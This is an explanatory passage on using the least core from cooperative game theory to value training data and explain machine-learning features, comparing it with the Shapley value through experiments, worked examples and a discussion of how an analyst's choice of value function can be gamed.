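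Bigi and colleagues tested how quickly they could compute the margin for artificial communities with 10 to 200 users and no admission fees. Checking every coalition in a community of 200 would mean solving about 10⁶⁰ optimisation problems. Their fastest exact method instead solves one problem to find the coalition S and the energy exchanges among its members that make the ratio in the formula as small as possible.

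| Users | Single program | Constraint generation | Upper bound from leaving out one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 seconds | 173 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 50 | 140 seconds | 1,977 seconds | 148 seconds |
| 100 | 292 seconds | 8,825 seconds | 264 seconds |
| 200 | 643 seconds | 32,690 seconds | 583 seconds |

The upper bound matched the exact margin to at least six decimal places in every test. But all the communities were built from the same ten representative users, so the largest contained about 20 copies of each. Real communities are more varied, and as the example with four users shows, the coalition that determines the margin can leave out more than one user.

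## Crediting features and training data in machine learning

Since 2021, researchers have also used the least core to divide credit among the features or training examples used in machine learning. Unlike towns and households in a joint project, most of these cannot choose to leave. A model learns to make predictions from training examples. Each example describes a case by its features, such as the size and age of a house, and gives the correct answer, such as its price. People who rely on the model may want to know which features drive its predictions, and people who pay for the examples may want to know what each one is worth.

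### Turning a model into a game

In a game for valuing training data, the players are the examples, or the people who supply them, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained only on the data in S. In a game for finding which features matter in general, the players are the features, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained with only the features in S. Gemp and colleagues also use a game that explains a single prediction, where v(S) is the output of an existing model when the features in S keep their actual values and the others take values from other cases. For an image, the players can be small square patches. Patches outside S are filled with a plain colour, and v(S) is the logit, the model's raw score for a class such as "cat".

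Suppose three sellers supply data for a classifier with two equally common classes, so guessing is right half the time. A coalition's value is the number of percentage points by which its data raise accuracy above 50 per cent.

| Data from | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points above guessing | 30 | 20 | 10 | 36 | 34 | 28 | 40 |

Each seller's data add less when the model already has other data. Such diminishing returns, which Yan and Procaccia note are typical of machine learning, tend to make the core empty. A can produce 30 points alone, and B and C can produce 28 together, but the three have only 40 to share. Either A or the other two must get at least (30 + 28 − 40)/2 = 9 points less than they could produce without the other side. At ε* = 9, A gets 21 and the other two share 19. The minimum-norm rule gives 11 of those to B and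 8 to C. The Shapley value gives about 20.7 to A, 12.7 to B and 6.7 to C.

### Which players can leave

The argument that the least core gives groups less reason to leave also applies to data sellers, who may opt out if they are underpaid, as Yan and Procaccia point out. The argument works only if v(S) is what the members of S could earn elsewhere. Even if each point of accuracy has a fixed price, A can earn 30 alone only if another buyer wants a model trained on A's data.

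The sellers are in a much weaker position when there is only one buyer. We can model this buyer as a fourth player, without whom no group of sellers can earn anything. The core is then non-empty, but it gives A at most 12, B at most 6 and C at most 4, because those are the amounts the buyer would lose without each of them. The payment of 21 to A assumed that A could sell elsewhere, which we cannot determine from a list of accuracies.

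Features and patches have no outside options, but an allocation can still serve as a simple approximation of the model, in which the value v(S) of any set S of features is roughly x(S), the sum of the amounts allocated to them. Li and colleagues interpret the least core as the approximation that minimises the largest amount by which x(S) falls below v(S). The Shapley value corresponds to minimising a weighted sum of squared errors. A shortfall means that the explanation understates what some set of features can do by itself. Since features cannot leave in response, a defender of the least core needs another reason to care more about the worst understatement than about the overall quality of the approximation.

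### Removing the most valuable data

Yan and Procaccia began this line of research by testing how well each method ranks training data. They removed the highest-ranked 5 per cent of the examples, retrained the model, and repeated the process. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly. They also tried removing the lowest-ranked examples first, which should reduce accuracy only slightly and may even improve it.

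One data set had 200 artificial examples with 50 features each, and the other had 600 photographs of dogs and fish. Computing each v(S) requires training a classifier, so every method had the same budget of 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 or 50,000 coalition values. The least core, computed from a random sample of coalitions, ranked the artificial examples clearly better than two established methods of estimating the Shapley value did. On the photographs, it was slightly better than the stronger of the two.

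However, both Shapley methods were far from converging. On the artificial data, they would have needed about 2.2 million and 11 million coalition values, so even the largest budget was less than 3 per cent of what either required. An exact least core would have needed all 2²⁰⁰ values. The results suggest that the least core ranks data better when computing time is short, but they do not show that it would beat an accurate Shapley value.

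Kera and colleagues also compared their entropic least core with the Shapley value on these data. When they removed the highest-ranked examples first, average accuracy was lower with the least core's rankings than with the Shapley rankings, by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points on the artificial data and 0.3 to 0.6 points on the photographs. When they removed the lowest-ranked examples first, the least core's advantage was always less than 0.8 points, and with the smallest budget it was too small to distinguish from chance.

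Yan and Procaccia also mislabeled a fifth of a set of 1,000 emails and used least-core payments to look for the errors. Correcting the emails with the lowest payments first improved the classifier much faster than correcting emails at random. They did not compare the least core with the Shapley value in this experiment, so it shows only that the payments carry some information about data quality.

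Gemp and colleagues ran the removal test on other data, with 50,000 coalition values for each method and 1,000 repetitions. The least core was better at finding the most important examples in sets of Boston house prices and breast cancer diagnoses. The Shapley value did better on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 human judgements of which of two language models answered a question better. The players were 1,000 of these judgements. The model learned a chess-style rating for each of 20 language models, and v(S) measured how well the ratings predicted 10,000 other judgements. With 1,000 players, 50,000 coalition values cover only about 50 random joining orders, so a tight budget does not always favour the least core. Gemp and colleagues leave open why the results differ.

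Results for features were just as mixed. Li and colleagues added features to tree-based models in order of their ranking and measured how quickly the output rose on 12 data sets. The minimum-norm least core beat the best of ten Shapley value variants on six, although the best variant was chosen separately for each data set. A rule that minimises the fifth powers of the errors, and lets the payments add up to any total, beat the least core on ten data sets. Requiring the payments to add up to v(N) may therefore make feature rankings worse.

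Yan and Procaccia thought that removal tests should in principle favour the Shapley value, since it measures the contribution of individuals while the least core deals with groups. But neither the Shapley value nor the least core is designed to produce the best order for removing or adding players. Li and colleagues give two four-player games in which ordering by Shapley value is the best way to add players, but in the sum of the two games, ordering by Shapley value is the worst way.

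These tests also depend only on the order of the payments. The least core and the Shapley value both rank the three sellers in the order A, B, C, so a removal test would give both methods the same score, even though C gets 8 under one and 6.7 under the other. The tests are therefore a poor guide if the purpose is to pay people, who care mostly about how much they get.

### Features that help until the picture is complete

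Nagarajan and colleagues give a reason to prefer the least core even when no one can leave. As in the earlier six-player game, the Shapley value can give positive credit to contextual distractors. In an image, these are features that raise a model's score when little else is visible but lower it when the whole image is present.

Let D be a group of patches and C all the other patches. Suppose that adding D to C lowers the score by γ, so that v(N) − v(C) = −γ. In any least-core allocation, C gets at least v(C) − ε*, which leaves

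x(D) = v(N) − x(C) ≤ v(N) − v(C) + ε* = ε* − γ.

If D does more harm than ε*, its total payment must therefore be negative. For the two distractors in the six-player game, γ is 50 and ε* is 30, so the limit is −20, which is what the pair received.

For comparison, treat D as a single player and let r_j be the average change in the score from adding D to j of the m other patches. The Shapley value of D is the average of r₀, r₁, …, r_m, since every position in the joining order is equally likely. Subtracting the upper limit on x(D) gives

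Shapley value of D − x(D) ≥ (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_m)/(m + 1) + γ − ε*.

For example, if the effect of D falls steadily from +2 on a blank image to −1 on the full one, the average is ½ and the gap is at least 1.5 − ε*. A large ε* can make this bound useless.

Treating the two distractors as a single player, D, also changes their Shapley values. In the six-player game, the pair adds 10 to any group of fewer than four useful players and subtracts 50 from all four, so its Shapley value as one player is (4 × 10 − 50)/5 = −2. As separate players, the distractors get +3 each. An analyst who already suspected the pair could see the harm without the least core, either from the Shapley value of −2 or by comparing v(N) with v(C).

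To test the theory, Nagarajan and colleagues trained two image classifiers to recognise dogs, cats and birds. They added a red marker to every dog picture, 30 per cent of the cat pictures and none of the bird pictures. The marker raised the score for "cat" when little of the cat was visible, perhaps because it ruled out a bird, but lowered the score when most of the cat was visible. For each classifier, they chose 100 cat pictures that showed this reversal and divided each picture into 64 patches. The table gives the average credit for patches that the marker largely covered. The Banzhaf value is an average like the Shapley value, but gives every coalition equal weight.

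| Classifier | Least core | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.22 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The least core gave the marker less credit in both cases, but the theorem does not explain why. Its proof uses the constraint for C, the whole image without the marker. The least-core program used 6,400 random coalitions, each containing about half the patches, so C was almost certainly not among them. An analyst who suspects a particular region can add the constraint for the image without that region, which takes one more run of the model. The bound then holds with the sampled program's ε in place of ε*.

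Averages can also reflect the harm if they give more weight to nearly complete images. Nagarajan and colleagues treated the marker as one player and varied the probability of including each other patch. At a probability of 0.2, averaging gave the marker 0.46 more credit than the least core did in ResNet-50 and 1.74 more in ViT-B/16. At 0.8, averaging gave it 0.15 less in ResNet-50 and 0.09 less in ViT-B/16. They warn that too much weight on nearly complete images would hide how a feature helps in other contexts. Still, much of the difference between the two approaches comes from which contexts they emphasise.

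The same pattern appeared in ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. In a picture of a stove, adding the fire to one set of patches lowered the score for "stove" from 9.00 to 7.80. The Shapley value still credited the fire with 3.60, while the least core gave it 0.85. In a picture of a flagpole, adding the flag lowered the score from 9.87 to 7.05. The Shapley value credited the flag with 3.76, and the least core gave it 1.77.

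The Shapley value gave more credit than the least core to 82.5 per cent of the 354 such regions for ResNet-50 and 80.6 per cent of the 108 for ViT-B/16. For randomly placed regions that also affected the score, the figures were 33.1 and 40.5 per cent. Nagarajan and colleagues had selected the first group because their effect changed from positive to negative, so the percentages don't measure how common distractors are. The least core also gave these regions positive credit on average, 1.26 for ResNet-50 and 1.65 for ViT-B/16, so a user would not have found the harmful features by looking for negative credit. Sampling may partly explain this, since Kera and colleagues found that it makes harmful players harder to identify.

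### Stability bands

An explanation usually gives one number per feature, even when many other divisions of the credit would be just as stable. Delbianco and Tohmé instead report a "stability band" for each feature, which runs from the lowest to the highest share the feature gets anywhere in the core, or in the least core if the core is empty.

In their game, v(S) is the variance of a model's predictions when the features in S take their actual values and the others stay at their averages. They first applied it to a linear model of the prices of 807 mobile phones. In a linear model, features affect v only separately and in pairs, so the Shapley value is also the prenucleolus and lies at the centre of every band. The table shows each feature's percentage of the total variance, along with results from two standard explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP calculates Shapley values for individual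 predictions, and LIME fits a simple model around each prediction. The usual summary for both methods averages the absolute sizes of the effects.

| Feature | Stability band | Shapley value | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer rating | 30.0 to 63.3 | 46.6 | 42.5 | 38.2 |
| Storage | 16.0 to 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.9 | 28.0 |
| Battery | 5.9 to 26.7 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| Main camera | 4.5 to 8.9 | 6.7 | 12.6 | 14.8 |
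| Front camera | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Rating, storage and battery together explain about 90.5 per cent of the variance without the cameras. SHAP credits them with only 85.6 per cent, about 5 points too little, and LIME credits them with about 7 points too little. Both methods give the main camera more than any core allocation would.

SHAP and LIME are not designed to divide variance, so this comparison is a little unfair to them. Variance depends on squared effects, so it gives large effects more weight than an average of absolute sizes does. The LIME shares in this example are proportional to the sizes of the model's coefficients. The shortfall shows that these shares are a poor guide to variance, but they may be a good guide to how strongly the prediction responds to each feature.

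The rating's band is wide because rating, storage and battery tend to rise together, and the core does not determine how to divide credit for the variance they explain jointly. More data would not narrow the band, so the bands are not margins of error either. When Delbianco and Tohmé refitted the model to 50 random resamples of the phones, the core was empty in 58 per cent of them, though ε* never exceeded 1.4 per cent of the variance.

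A removal test would not have shown any difference between SHAP, LIME and the Shapley value of the variance game. All three rank the phone features in the same order, so they received identical scores.

The second application was a model that forecasts the size of retail orders from 15 features. Its core is empty, and ε* is 61 per cent of the total variance. A shortfall this large is possible because features can cancel each other out. Suppose a model predicts x − y, where x and y each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ½. Each feature alone produces a variance of 1, and the two together also produce only 1. Splitting that total equally gives each feature ½, which is ½ less than it produces alone.

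In the retail model, the group with the largest shortfall in credit consists of store, product, discount, unit cost and sales channel. The published shares and shortfalls imply that these five features alone produce about 1.36 times the variance of the full model. Under the Shapley value, their combined credit falls short of that amount by 79 per cent of the total variance. The Shapley value also lies outside the least-core band for six of the 15 features. It differs most from the nucleolus on profit margin, which gets −1 per cent under the Shapley value and −20 per cent under the nucleolus. The least-core band for margin runs from −30 to −10 per cent, so every least-core allocation treats margin as offsetting variation that other features produce.

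However, any two of unit price, unit cost and margin determine the third. To calculate the value of the five-feature group, the analyst varies unit cost while holding price and margin at their averages, which creates orders that could not exist. The empty core may therefore reflect how the model behaves on impossible inputs more than how it forecasts real orders. The model also has no predictive skill, since it did slightly worse on new orders than a forecast that always gives the average.

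Simplifying the game can hide the fact that its core is empty. Delbianco and Tohmé fitted simpler versions of v to 2,000 of the 32,768 coalitions. A version with only pairwise interactions matched the values of the other coalitions fairly well, but its nucleolus was off by up to 18 per cent of the variance for a single feature. Including interactions among three features reduced this error to 2 per cent. Allowing no negative interactions guaranteed that the simplified game had a stable allocation, but in the real game that allocation left one group short by 72 per cent of the variance, more than the unavoidable 61 per cent.

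### Choosing v, and choosing it dishonestly

The credit assigned in these games always depends on how the analyst defines v, because solution concepts don't determine v. For example, an analyst can replace missing features with averages, values from other cases, or values plausible given the remaining features. Delbianco and Tohmé accept that their results hold only for the game they chose. Yan and Procaccia say that both the core and the Shapley value are unsuitable for non-additive models, and they blame how researchers set up the game rather than the solution concepts.

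Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, studied how much choices in defining a coalition's value can change the payments for training data. They considered semivalues, a family of weighted averages that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values. One choice is what value to give coalitions with too little data to train a sensible model. Another is whether to measure error by its average square or by the square root of that average, although both always rank models in the same order. A third is how heavily to count false alarms relative to correct detections.

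Each decision could change the results considerably. In a credit data set, changing how v treats small coalitions could move the typical example's Shapley value by about five times the average value, and some examples' values by up to 15 times the average. Diehl and Wilson also showed that a dishonest analyst can, with little extra effort, search the defensible versions of v for the one that most favours a chosen group. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) independently reports the same sensitivity and proposes a way to measure how much a ranking depends on v.

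Neither paper tested the least core, but much of their criticism applies to it because it also depends on the choice of v. As with any other rule, an analyst can compute the least core for several versions of v and publish the most convenient result. In the example of the three data sellers, suppose the analyst decides that no single seller's data are enough to train a model, and sets v(A), v(B) and v(C) to 0. The least-core payments change from (21, 11, 8) to (18, 12, 10). The Shapley value changes more, from (20.7, 12.7, 6.7) to (15.7, 12.7, 11.7). C would favour this version of v under either rule.

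With many players, the usual method of sampling coalitions uniformly at random happens to protect the least core from this trick. A sample drawn this way from 200 training examples will practically never include a coalition with fewer than 20 members, so the values of such small coalitions have no effect. The Banzhaf value also gives small coalitions little weight, and Diehl and Wilson found that its rankings changed much less than Shapley rankings when they altered these coalitions' values. An analyst who samples coalition sizes evenly, to keep small groups from getting too little credit, loses this protection.

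Rescaling the score creates a problem specific to the core. Suppose the analyst cubes the sellers' values and divides them by 1,600, which keeps the total at 40 and the models in the same order from worst to best. A alone is now worth 16.9 instead of 30, and B and C together are worth 13.7 instead of 28. The payments (21, 11, 8), which left A 9 short, now leave no coalition short. If no value is negative and every smaller coalition is worth less than the grand coalition, a steep enough rescaling always makes the core non-empty.

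An analyst can therefore claim, without paying any seller more, that no group of sellers is underpaid. This fails if v(S) is the money that S could earn elsewhere, because the sellers can check that figure against other offers. Where no market provides such offers, Diehl and Wilson suggest that the parties could agree on how to define v, or that regulators could limit the choice.
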